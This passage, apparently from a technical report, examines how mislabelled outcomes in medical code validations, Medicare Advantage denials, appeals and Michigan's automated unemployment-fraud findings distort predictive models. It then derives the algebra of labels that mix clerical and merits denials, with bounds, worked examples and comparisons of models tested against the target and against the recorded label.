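The accuracy of a code also depends on what it describes. *Diagnostic Performance of Prostate Cancer Disease‐Specific Phenotypes Identified Using Real‐World Databases* (Vyas, Kamat and colleagues, 2025) collected validations of prostate cancer codes. In four studies, codes for cancer that had spread had sensitivities from 73 to 95 percent and PPVs from 78 to 100 percent. Codes did much worse at finding *biochemical recurrence*, a rise in a blood marker after treatment. In a study of 1,151 patients, diagnosis codes had a sensitivity of 10 percent and a PPV of 31 percent against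 chart review. Also counting patients who had started chemotherapy raised sensitivity to 19 percent but lowered specificity from 98 to 83 percent. Doctors detect this kind of recurrence from a laboratory value, and claims have no consistently used code for it.

The same code can perform differently in different data. At one New Jersey hospital, the code for cancer that had spread to the bone had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 100 percent for any spread of the disease. In Medicare claims linked to a national cancer registry, the same code had a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 54 percent for spread to the bone. The second study checked the code against a registry rather than patient charts, which may account for part of the difference. A developer can't assume that a validation done elsewhere applies to their own extract.

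### A second look at Medicare Advantage denials

Reviewers can check decisions in the same way as diagnoses. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for private Medicare Advantage plans in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Investigators collected all 282,830 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, then sampled 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals of payment.

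Before judging any decision, coding experts threw out 70 of the 500 cases. Some were exact duplicates, which HHS OIG excluded because "they were not denials based on the merits of the case". In others, the insurer had already paid the provider a fixed amount per patient, and the provider filed the claim only to document a visit. Some providers had marked the claim as one Medicare should refuse so they could bill a second insurer. Some insurers' systems recorded a Medicare "denial" as a routine step before paying the same claim under Medicaid.

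Almost all of the discarded cases were payment denials. HHS OIG weighted the sample to represent all denials that week and estimated that 160,378 of the 270,378 recorded payment denials were eligible for review. The other 41 percent, about 110,000, were mostly the kinds of events just described. A few may have been real refusals of extras such as gym memberships, which HHS OIG excluded because traditional Medicare doesn't cover them. At the insurer with the most payment denials, 39 of the 70 sampled cases were ineligible. Insurers had also left some categories off their lists before sampling began, so the share of unsuitable records in a raw file would be higher.

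Coding experts then checked each of the remaining 430 cases against Medicare's coverage rules and, for payments, the insurer's billing rules. They could settle 268 without a physician, for example because the patient had left the plan or the claim was late. The other 162, or 38 percent of the reviewed sample, needed a physician to judge medical necessity. The share among all denials was probably much smaller, because the sample took equal numbers of payment and prior authorization denials, although payment denials were about 13 times as common.

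HHS OIG estimated that 13.3 percent of the prior authorization denials (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent) were for requests that met Medicare's rules. The estimate for eligible payment denials was 18.1 percent (11.7 to 26.8 percent).

Some of these errors concern paperwork. One insurer refused Botox for a bladder condition, saying it lacked records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, but those records were already in the file. In another case, software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider look out-of-network. The insurer told HHS OIG that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. A denial can therefore be coded as missing paperwork when the paperwork was in the file, and a software fault can put the same wrong label on many claims.

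Whether other denials count as errors depends on which rule the reviewers applied. One insurer refused an MRI of a 69-year-old patient's injured hand because the patient had not first had an x-ray. Medicare doesn't require one, and the physicians judged the scan necessary. But CMS lets insurers use additional clinical criteria that don't contradict Medicare's rules, and HHS OIG could not tell from the existing guidance whether CMS would have considered several of these denials improper. The 13.3 percent is therefore an error rate for the target "meets Medicare's coverage rules", and the rate could be lower for the target "the insurer was allowed to refuse".

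The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that the findings were misleading. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports AHIP's argument that plans had approved 95 percent of prior authorization requests in 2018 and that the investigators faulted only 33 of 247 denials. If plans denied 5 percent of requests and 13 percent of those denials were wrong, wrong denials would be less than 1 percent of all requests. That is a fair point about how often patients are wrongly refused, but 13 percent of a developer's training examples labeled "denied" would still be wrong, regardless of how many approvals the data included.

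HHS OIG sampled only denials, the first row of the two-by-two table, so the number of approved requests that failed Medicare's rules is unknown. For prior authorization, its results imply a PPV, the share of denied requests that failed the rules, of about 87 percent. For payments, the PPV is about 82 percent among eligible denials. Of all 270,378 recorded payment denials, including duplicates, the reviewers' results support only about 49 percent as justified by the rules, and those include late claims and other clerical rejections.

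### Michigan's fraud determinations

Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined a far worse set of records. Around 2013, it began using software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). The Eastern District of Michigan, the federal trial court that heard a suit by claimants, describes a system that searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, determined whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

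The software also sent claimants questionnaires. According to the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the agency's rules "mandated a finding of fraud" whenever a claimant did not answer one. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The label "fraud" therefore mixed people who had lied about their earnings with people who had not returned a form.

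The agency reviewed these findings in stages, and the results differ according to how much staff had been involved.

| Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by software alone (reviewed in 2016) | 20,965 of 22,427 | 93% |
| Flagged by software, with some staff involvement (reviewed by May 2017) | 6,872 of 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All cases reviewed by August 2017 | About 44,000 of more than 62,000 | 70% |

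The exact count in the first row comes from *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) in Michigan Building Trades, a union newspaper. The Associated Press (2017) gives the same number of reviewed cases and the same 93 percent. The second row comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the final tally, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the agency's parent department, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, confirms the refunds of more than $20.8 million. The final tally is larger than the 53,633 cases that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives for the automated system between late 2013 and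 mid-2015, so the agency must have widened the review.

In 72 percent of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in January, loses her job, and collects benefits in February and March. Averaged over the 13 weeks of the quarter, her wages are $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while collecting benefits. The record is wrong because the calculation assumes she earned the same amount every week, and that assumption would produce the same false finding for anyone who lost a job mid-quarter. The error is feature-dependent, so a model given the date of the job loss could learn it.

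Cases with staff involvement had a much lower error rate, but that involvement may not have caused the whole difference. These cases had included contact with the claimant, and claimants the agency reached may have differed from those who never answered. Staff who were involved also did not always judge cases independently. The court noted that the named plaintiffs' cases may not have been fully automatic, but the agency had applied the same rules to them.

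### Appeals

On appeal, someone rereads the case file and decides whether the first decision was right, and the organization records the answer. This resembles a validation study that needs no extra data collection, but an insurer's appealed cases are not a random sample, as a researcher's would be.

KFF reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024 and received at least 262,982 appeals, or about three for every 1,000 denials. It says insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials on appeal. The published counts, 165,863 upheld out of 262,982, give 63 percent, and the difference may arise because the government withholds small numbers. Patients took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer, but too many values are missing to calculate the outcomes.

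If insurers overturned roughly a third of appealed denials, it wouldn't follow that a third of all denials were wrong. The table shows why, using three invented insurers that each issue 10,000 denials and receive 100 appeals. For simplicity, every appeal reaches the right answer.

| | Wrong denials | Wrong denials appealed | Correct denials appealed | Overturn rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
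| Insurer A | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 10% |
| Insurer B | 6,000 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Insurer C | 9,000 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 90% |

At Insurer A, patients and doctors mostly know when they have a good case, and they are about 13 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one. At Insurer B, they appeal both at the same rate. At Insurer C, they are six times as likely to appeal a correct denial as a wrong one, which could happen if most wrong denials went to clinics without the staff to appeal them. The overturn rate equals the error rate only at Insurer B, and an analyst couldn't tell from the appeal data which of the three insurers it came from.

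Real appeal figures leave the share of wrong denials just as uncertain. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of the denials appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of all denials were wrong. If every unappealed denial was also wrong, the figure would be 99 percent. HHS OIG concludes only that insurers initially refused some patients medically necessary care, and says the result raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

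The file reviews found errors that appeals missed. In HHS OIG's 2022 sample, insurers reversed every wrongful prior authorization denial that a patient or provider had appealed. But OIG estimated that within three months insurers had reversed only about a fifth of all prior authorization denials for requests that met Medicare's rules, and about a third of wrongful payment denials. The rest were still recorded as denials. In Michigan, the 62,000 reviewed cases concerned people who had not appealed. A developer who corrected the fraud label only where an appeal had succeeded would have left about 44,000 false findings in the data.

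An earlier HHS OIG report found that between 2014 and 2016, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 75 percent of the denials that people appealed. People appealed only 1 percent of denials, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's summary of the report. The file review found that 13 percent of prior authorization denials were wrong. The years and the mix of cases differ, but the overturn rate would have been a very poor estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong.

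A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that a high overturn rate may reflect bad initial decisions or requests that arrived without the necessary documents. If the clinic sends the missing records with its appeal, the insurer can be right both to deny the request at first and to approve it later. The label "overturned" therefore covers both corrected judgments and completed paperwork.

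Insurers' own practices also affect the overturn rate. In the same KFF data, which cover the largest insurers in 2025, plans overturned 67 percent of appealed prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent on HealthCare.gov. Within Medicare Advantage, the rate was over 90 percent at Centene and 40 percent at Kaiser Permanente. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, Medicare automatically sends it to an independent reviewer, and HHS OIG has suggested that this encourages plans to review the first appeal more carefully. In the other two markets, an upheld denial gets no automatic outside review, so "upheld" mostly means that the insurer confirmed its own decision.

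### First denials and final denials

Most denials that insurers later reverse are never formally appealed. Instead, the clinic corrects the claim and resubmits it. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, tracked every submission of 234.2 million claims from 2019, using data from more than 150 health plans. They counted a claim as initially denied if the insurer refused any submission, and as appealed if the provider resubmitted it for any reason. Their "appeals" therefore include corrections, which is why they find far more appeals than KFF does. They weighted each claim by Medicare's price for the service, so their rates are shares of spending.

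For services by doctors and other professionals, Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 10.5 percent and commercial plans 7.8 percent. After resubmissions, the final denial rates were almost equal, at 4.1 and 4.2 percent. A model would learn that Medicare Advantage was the stricter payer if it were trained on first denials, but not if it were trained on final ones.

Weinreb and Landon also compared *safety-net providers*, which treat many low-income patients, with all others. They defined this group as the fifth of professionals with the largest share of patients enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, and the fifth of hospitals with the highest scores on a measure of low-income patient share.

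| Service | Provider | Initially denied | Later paid, as a share of those | Finally denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Safety-net | 13.6% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| Professional | Other | 9.2% | 51.3% | 4.5% |
| Hospital inpatient | Safety-net | 18.3% | 64.0% | 6.6% |
| Hospital inpatient | Other | 14.7% | 70.7% | 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient | Safety-net | 13.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% |
| Hospital outpatient | Other | 12.9% | 50.9% | 6.3% |

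For professional and inpatient care, safety-net providers had more first denials and recovered payment on fewer of them. Their final denial rate for professional services was about 1.6 times that of other providers. For outpatient care, they had slightly more first denials but fewer final ones. Medicaid covers a larger share of these providers' patients and denies many professional claims, but the gaps remained after Weinreb and Landon adjusted for the mix of insurers.

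The study suggests four possible causes. Safety-net providers may have fewer staff to prepare claims and contest denials, or less power to negotiate contract terms. Their patients move in and out of coverage more often. The providers may also bill more aggressively or provide more low-value care. The first three causes would produce mostly clerical rejections and coverage disputes, and only the last concerns the merits of the care. The data contain no denial reasons, so the study can't determine how much each cause contributes. It also excludes care after a hospital stay, where the other reviews found many disputed denials.

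Using final outcomes as labels instead of first denials removes some clerical rejections, because clinics have had the chance to fix their mistakes, but the rejections that remain may be concentrated among providers with the least money. Suppose two clinics each bill for a necessary scan and leave out a birth date. One has a billing office, corrects the form and gets paid. The other has nobody to correct it and gives up. Both scans were denied at first, but their final labels are "paid" and "denied" because the clinics had different resources.

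### Reviewers also make mistakes

All of these comparisons depend on the second review being more reliable than the first. An insurer could object, with some justification, that a reviewer who disagrees with a denial is only offering another opinion. HHS OIG acknowledges that its results depend on its reviewers' judgments and on the records insurers supplied.

Its safeguards mainly protected against counting too many denials as wrong. If the first physician judged a service necessary, a panel of three had to agree before HHS OIG counted the denial as wrong. If the first physician judged it unnecessary, the denial usually stood on that one opinion. The design therefore probably lowers the estimated error rate, since a single strict reviewer could keep a wrong denial from being counted. A coding expert also independently reviewed some cases a second time, but the description of the method doesn't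 include a rate of agreement.

Agreement between reviewers is the usual evidence that a reference standard is reliable, but the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each judge 90 percent of denials accurately and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82 percent of cases, because both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent. Two reviewers who never open the files, and who each call a random nine denials in ten correct, will also agree on 82 percent. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest value that difference could take. Kappa is 0 for the reviewers who never open the files. If the sample has equal numbers of right and wrong denials, chance agreement for the first pair is 50 percent and their kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64.

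The effect of reviewer error depends on the rate being measured. Suppose HHS OIG's reviewers caught every wrong prior authorization denial but also faulted one correct denial in 20. The true error rate would then be about 9 percent instead of 13. If they faulted one in ten, it would be below 4 percent. If they missed a quarter of the wrong denials and made no other mistakes, it would be about 18 percent. The rate for Michigan's automated fraud findings is much less sensitive to reviewer error. Even if reviewers had wrongly cleared one real fraud in five, about 92 percent of the findings would still have been false.

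Errors in the reference review matter more when a condition is rare. In February 2024, Schuemie and colleagues had GPT-4 review 25,000 patient summaries for rheumatoid arthritis so that they could measure sensitivity as well as PPV. The review cost about $900, compared with the $2.5 million they estimate for human reviewers. Judged against GPT-4's verdicts, a standard rule for finding the disease in patient records had a PPV of 56.5 percent and a sensitivity of 93.0 percent. But GPT-4 accepted only 360 of the 25,000 patients as true cases. If it wrongly accepted 1 percent of the patients without the disease, about 250 of those 360 would be mistakes, and both measures would be unreliable.

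The same researchers showed how much a reviewer's instructions can affect the verdict. They tested GPT-4 on 358 human reviews, which they used to develop their method. When the instructions asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4 answered yes for almost everyone, and its specificity was 3.2 percent. Having it weigh the evidence and write a short account of the case raised specificity to 19.4 percent. Adding a reminder that a recorded diagnosis is not enough raised it to 83.1 percent but lowered sensitivity from 97.5 to 81.9 percent. Human reviewers also work from written instructions, and they would probably find fewer errors in the record if told to presume it correct.

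Human reviewers in the study also differed from one another, and both they and the models did worse on acute bronchitis and viral hepatitis A. For hepatitis, Schuemie and colleagues blame missing laboratory data, since the records showed which tests a doctor had ordered but not the results, a problem that more training for the reviewers would not fix. Where the file lacks the deciding fact, reviewers can agree only by making the same guess, and a developer who tests a model against their verdicts can't tell a difference of a few percentage points from the reviewers' errors.

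## The mathematics of a label that mixes two kinds of denial

Case reviews measure how many labels are wrong. The damage to a model also depends on which cases are mislabeled, and a little algebra shows how.

### Two chances in one score

Let x stand for the model's inputs for a case, such as the procedure, the patient's age and the clinic. Let a(x) be the chance that a case with those inputs fails a clerical check. Let m(x) be the chance that the insurer denies it on the merits if the merits are reached. Out of 1,000 such cases, the clerical checks stop 1,000 × a. The insurer then judges the other 1,000 × (1 − a) on the merits and refuses a fraction m of them. Both groups go into the record as "denied", so the recorded denial rate r(x) is

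r(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x)) × m(x)

A flexible model trained on the mixed label will approach r(x) as its training data grow. Here are two cases with their scores.

| | Clerical failure, a | Merits denial if reached, m | Recorded denial rate, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314 |
| Case B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24 |

The model ranks A as riskier, although B is ten times as likely to fail on the merits. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 cases of each type and its physicians have time to read 1,000 files. If they follow the scores, they read the A files and find about 20 cases that fail on the merits. They would have found about 200 in the B files. These counts assume that cases with clerical faults are otherwise like the rest. More data would not help, because the model already predicts its label as well as anyone could.

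The formula can also be written as r = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − m), since the insurer pays only if the case passes both tests. The insurer pays case A with probability 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686 and case B with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. B would rank above A only if its chance of failing on the merits rose from 20 percent to about 28 percent.

Raising a by one percentage point raises r by 1 − m points, and raising m by one point raises r by 1 − a points. For case A those increases are 0.98 and 0.70 points, so an increase in clerical risk raises the score more than an equal increase in merits risk. The ranking therefore mostly follows whichever chance varies more from case to case. That is likely to be the clerical chance where clerical rejections outnumber clinical ones by about 33 to 1, as in the Massachusetts claims.

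### When the ranking survives

If every case has the same chance of a clerical failure, a is a constant and r is a rising straight line in m. A case with a higher m always gets a higher r, so the mixed label leaves the ranking intact. This is class-conditional noise. The general formula is in a proof by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*:

recorded probability = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true probability + ρ₋

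Here ρ₊ is the chance that a true positive gets a negative label, and ρ₋ is the chance that a true negative gets a positive one. For a mixed label, ρ₋ equals a, because a sound claim is labeled "denied" whenever it fails a clerical check. ρ₊ is zero, because a claim that would fail on the merits is labeled "denied" either way. Substituting these values gives the formula for r again. The proof requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1, which here means only that some cases pass the clerical checks.

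Noise does change the right cutoff. Suppose a is 0.166, the administrative share of all lines in Massachusetts, and an insurer wants to refuse claims that are more likely than not to fail on the merits. If it refuses every claim with a score above 0.5, it will refuse some whose real chance of failing is as low as 40 percent. The right cutoff for the recorded score is (1 + a)/2, or 0.583. Noise also shrinks the differences between cases, here by a factor of 0.834, so the model needs more data to tell them apart. In one of the error bounds that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the penalty is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 1.2 in this example but would be 10 if nine cases in ten failed a clerical check.

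Clerical failures are rarely random, though. They depend on who fills out the form and how complicated it is, so the noise is feature-dependent, a harder problem that Natarajan and colleagues leave to future work. Such noise can reverse a ranking, as cases A and B show, but it doesn't always. If a never falls as m rises, then (1 − a) never rises as (1 − m) falls, and the order of the cases stays the same. That might happen if the procedures most often judged unnecessary also required the longest forms. The order can change when clerical failures are common among cases that are sound on the merits.

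Error rates can also differ between two groups while staying constant within each. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) re-examined data on a program that gives extra care to high-risk patients, using medical cost as the proxy for medical need. Among patients outside the program, the proxy was wrongly positive for 37 percent of those without the need and wrongly negative for 39 percent of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 percent. They find this consistent with closer medical supervision of enrolled patients, which raises costs.

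Putting these rates into the formula gives a recorded chance of 0.37 + 0.24 × the true chance for a patient outside the program, and 0.64 + 0.23 × the true chance for an enrolled one. An enrolled patient with no chance of high need would therefore have a recorded chance of 0.64, higher than the 0.61 for a patient outside the program who was certain to have high need. If the error rates are constant within each group, as the paper assumes, a model that is trained on the uncorrected proxy and can tell the groups apart will rank every enrolled patient above everyone else.

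### Groups with more clerical failures

Suppose two groups of clinics have patients who are equally likely to need the care they request, and 5 percent of claims from each group would fail on the merits. Well-staffed clinics make a clerical mistake on 10 percent of claims and understaffed ones on 25 percent. Their recorded denial rates are then 14.5 percent and 28.75 percent. The difference of (0.25 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05), or 14.25 points, comes entirely from clerical mistakes. A model trained on these records that is given the clinic, or can infer it from the address or billing pattern, will score patients of understaffed clinics as about twice as likely to be asking for unnecessary care.

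The scores still rank claims correctly within each group, because a is constant there, but not across groups. A claim from an understaffed clinic with no chance of failing on the merits scores 0.25, while a claim from a well-staffed clinic reaches that score only if its chance of failing on the merits is about 17 percent.

If the inputs don't distinguish the two groups, the model can't treat them differently. With equal numbers of claims from each group, everyone gets a score of about 21.6 percent, so the understaffed clinics' mistakes also raise the scores of patients at the well-staffed clinics.

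Giving the model more information can make the problem worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a condition under which an extra input improves predictions of the proxy but worsens predictions of the target. When the model's prediction changes linearly with that input, the condition is that the input correlates positively with either the proxy or the target and negatively with the other, holding the remaining inputs fixed.

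Their example is policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer offenses to get the same record there. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, this person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will raise this person's risk score because of the neighborhood, when it should lower it.

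The same can happen with clinic size. Suppose half the claims come from large clinics with a = 0.05 and m = 0.04, and half from small clinics with a = 0.30 and m = 0.02. The recorded denial rates are 0.088 and 0.314. A model that includes clinic size learns these two rates, while a model without it scores every claim at their average, 0.201. The model without clinic size predicts the recorded label less well, but its mean squared error against the true merits rates is lower, at 0.029 compared with 0.044. Both models' scores are still far off, since no claim has more than a 4 percent chance of failing on the merits. Leaving out an input is therefore a poor substitute for a better label.

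A developer can calculate an input's correlation with the proxy but usually not with the target, so the decision to drop an input rests on an assumption about how the records were produced. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding inputs generally helps if the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise.

A developer might instead label clerical rejections as "not denied", reasoning that nobody found anything wrong with the care. The model then estimates (1 − a) × m, and the bias is reversed. With the rates above, 4.5 percent of claims from well-staffed clinics and 3.75 percent from understaffed ones would have a positive label, although the true rate is 5 percent for both. These low estimates harm patients if a high score brings help, but not if it leads to a refusal.

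Medical models have that problem when developers label untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, define it by laboratory tests, so an untested patient counts as negative. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk, the model can underestimate the less-tested group's risk, and doctors who follow the model will keep undertesting that group.

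Chang and colleagues measured whether a model ranks patients equally well within each group and across groups. They prove that even if one group is undertested, no gap in ranking quality arises when both groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same relationship between inputs and disease. When the distributions of inputs differ, the result depends on which group is undertested. In a simplified setting where the inputs fully determine the disease, undertesting the lower-risk group leaves no gap. By analogy, unequal clerical failure rates need not make ranking quality unequal, but they are likely to if the model's inputs contain information about the clinic.

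### What the records can identify

Suppose a data extract records outcomes only as "paid" or "denied". For each type of case, the developer can then estimate only r. If r is 0.20, then a could be 0.20 with m at 0, or a could be 0 with m at 0.20, or a could be 0.10 with m at 0.11. All of these pairs produce the same records, so a larger extract would only make the estimate of r more precise. The data show only that m is between 0 and r.

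Economists have studied the same problem since at least 1980, when Dale Poirier published a model of two yes-or-no decisions in which an outsider sees only whether both were yes. For example, a trainee stays at a company only if the company offers a job and the trainee wants it. When a trainee leaves, the outsider can't tell which side said no. Similarly, an insurer pays only claims that pass both tests.

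Poirier's model can sometimes separate the two decisions, but only by assuming that the probability of each follows a particular curve, the probit, as the inputs change. *Bivariate probit with partial observability*, a help page for the statistical software Stata, warns that the model is particularly hard to estimate when both equations use the same inputs, and that the data may not determine a unique answer. A developer who uses the same inputs for clerical failures and merits denials faces this problem.

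An input that affects only the clerical checks can help separate the two kinds of denial. Suppose that some clinics use old billing software and others use new, that the choice of software is unrelated to patients' medical needs, and that insurers pay 68 percent of claims from the old software and 80 percent from the new. The merits part is the same for both groups, so it cancels in the ratio 0.68/0.80 = 0.85, and claims from the old software pass the clerical checks 85 percent as often as claims from the new. Also, m can't exceed 20 percent, the lower of the two denial rates. But the level of a is still unknown, because clerical failures could cause anywhere from none to all of the denials under the new software.

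Reason codes help far more. Ho (1982), in *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model*, compared Poirier's case with others in which the outsider knows more. In one, the outsider always sees the first party's decision, but sees the second party's only if the first said yes. An insurer's records fit this case if it runs its clerical checks first and records a reason code for each refusal. In another, the outsider sees which party cast a veto but not whether the other would have cast one too. This resembles a dataset in which some payers check the paperwork first and others check the merits first.

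Ho calculated how much less precise the estimates become in each case, assuming that the probit curves are correct. The loss of precision was high when the outsider saw only the joint result. Any further information reduced it markedly, and the first piece helped the most. The loss was also smaller when fewer cases fell into the categories that the outsider couldn't tell apart. This suggests that, for a developer with a limited budget, even a coarse reason code is worth obtaining before a larger extract.

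#### What to do with cases that were not reached

With reason codes, a developer can estimate m directly from the cases that reached a merits decision. The clerical rejections remain a problem because nobody knows how they would have been decided on the merits. Each of the three simple ways to label them requires an assumption about that outcome.

| Treatment of clerical rejections | Quantity the model estimates | Case A | Case B | Implied assumption |
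|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label them "denied" | a + (1 − a)m | 0.314 | 0.24 | All would have failed on the merits |
| Label them "not denied" | (1 − a)m | 0.014 | 0.19 | None would have failed |
| Leave them out | m | 0.02 | 0.20 | They would have failed as often as similar cases that were reached |

The first two rows are also the worst-case bounds. Whatever the merits of the clerically rejected cases, the true chance that case A would fail on the merits is between 0.014 and 0.314, and the chance for case B is between 0.19 and 0.24. Training on the mixed label therefore means assuming that every case rejected on clerical grounds would also have failed on the merits. The width of the range is a, so it is narrow for cases with clean paperwork and wide for the rest.

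The two ranges overlap, so the codes don't prove that B is riskier than A. But for A to be riskier, at least 59 percent of its clerically rejected cases would have to fail on the merits, compared with 2 percent of those reviewed on the merits. That would be an extraordinary difference between cases with the same inputs.

The last row of the table assumes independence, meaning that among cases with the same inputs, failing a clerical check is unrelated to a case's merits. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that if this holds and every type of case has some chance of being decided on its merits, the data determine how accurate and how fair a model can be. Without independence, they get only ranges, and only for certain measures of accuracy and fairness. The second condition fails if, for example, an insurer's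 software rejects every claim from one clinic because of a wrong tax number. The records then contain no information about m for that clinic.

A denial for a misspelled name is plausibly independent of the claim's merit, but independence is doubtful for missing medical records, because a clinic may fail to send records that would not support its claim. The decision data can't show whether independence holds, because nobody recorded the facts needed to check it. Corrected and resubmitted claims offer a partial check, but the providers who resubmit probably have better claims or more staff.

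#### Bounds for Massachusetts

The shares from the Massachusetts Health Policy Commission show how much the assumption matters. Insurers refused 19.9 percent of lines for non-clinical reasons. They either paid the other 80.1 percent or refused them on clinical grounds. If we treat the paid lines as having passed the clinical test, this 80.1 percent are the cases that reached the test, and about 0.6 percent of them failed it, as calculated earlier.

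*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a formula that covers both extremes and the assumptions between them. The overall failure rate equals the rate among reached cases plus the unreached share times the gap, which is the failure rate of unreached cases minus that of reached cases. A gap of zero is the independence assumption, and allowing any possible gap gives the worst-case bounds. The formula applies to cases with the same inputs, but the same arithmetic works for the whole state.

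| Assumed failure rate among the unreached 19.9% of lines | Share of all lines that would fail the clinical test |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 0.5% to 20.4% |
| From the reached rate to 20 points above it | 0.6% to 4.6% |
| From the reached rate to 5 points above it | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| The same as the reached rate | 0.6% |

Without any assumption, the clinical failure rate could be as high as the overall denial rate, which is 40 times the recorded clinical rate. Under the modest assumption that clerically rejected care is at most five percentage points more likely to be unnecessary than other care, the clinical failure rate is at most about 1.6 percent.

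For the broader target of any merits denial, the lower bound rises to 3.2 percent because it includes the 2.7 percent of lines that the plan did not cover. The upper bound is still 20.4 percent. The 0.6 percent of lines without prior authorization may or may not count as merits denials.

These ranges depend on counting every paid line as a clinical pass. If only the lines refused on clinical grounds count as reached, the worst-case range runs from 0.5 to 100 percent. Linking corrected claims to the originals would fill in some unknown outcomes without any assumption, but would change the denominator from lines to services.

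Differences between the people who apply the clerical checks can also narrow the bounds, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows for selective labels in general. Suppose an insurer assigns claims at random to two clerks. One rejects 5 percent for clerical reasons, and physicians then refuse 2 percent of that clerk's claims on the merits, so between 2 and 7 percent would fail on the merits if physicians reviewed them all. The other clerk rejects 25 percent, and physicians refuse 1.5 percent, so the range is 1.5 to 26.5 percent. Because the claims were assigned at random, the true rate should be the same for both clerks and must lie in both ranges, which leaves the more lenient clerk's range of 2 to 7 percent.

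A developer who can pay reviewers to read some of the rejected files can narrow the range directly. *Hidden Tails* (2026), on the risk of rare, severe losses, recommends ranking the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. Here that would usually mean starting with the types of case where a is high, because their ranges are the widest.

### Testing against the recorded label

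Guerdan and colleagues note in *Ground(less) Truth* that researchers who try to improve decisions with models usually judge success by accuracy on the "ground-truth" labels already in the data. That accuracy can mislead. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims would fail on the merits. Clerical checks reject 15 percent of all claims regardless of merit, and insurers deny every failing claim that passes those checks. The record then contains 1,925 denials, which are the 500 failing claims and 1,425 sound ones with clerical faults.

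Two models each flag 1,000 claims. Model 1 uses the patient's medical history, which is unrelated to clerical faults in this example. Model 2 uses details of the clinic and the form. It predicts clerical faults well but has no information about medical need.

| | Would fail on the merits | Sound, clerically rejected | Sound, paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 flags | 400 | 90 | 510 | 1,000 |
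| Model 1 doesn't flag | 100 | 1,335 | 7,565 | 9,000 |
| Model 2 flags | 50 | 700 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Model 2 doesn't flag | 450 | 725 | 7,825 | 9,000 |

A test against the target counts only the first column as positive, while a test against the record counts the first two. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are positive (the same calculation as PPV), and *recall* is the share of positive claims that the model flags (the same as sensitivity).

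| | Model 1, target | Model 1, record | Model 2, target | Model 2, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | 49% | 5% | 75% |
| Recall | 80% | 25% | 10% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 81% | 86% | 86% |

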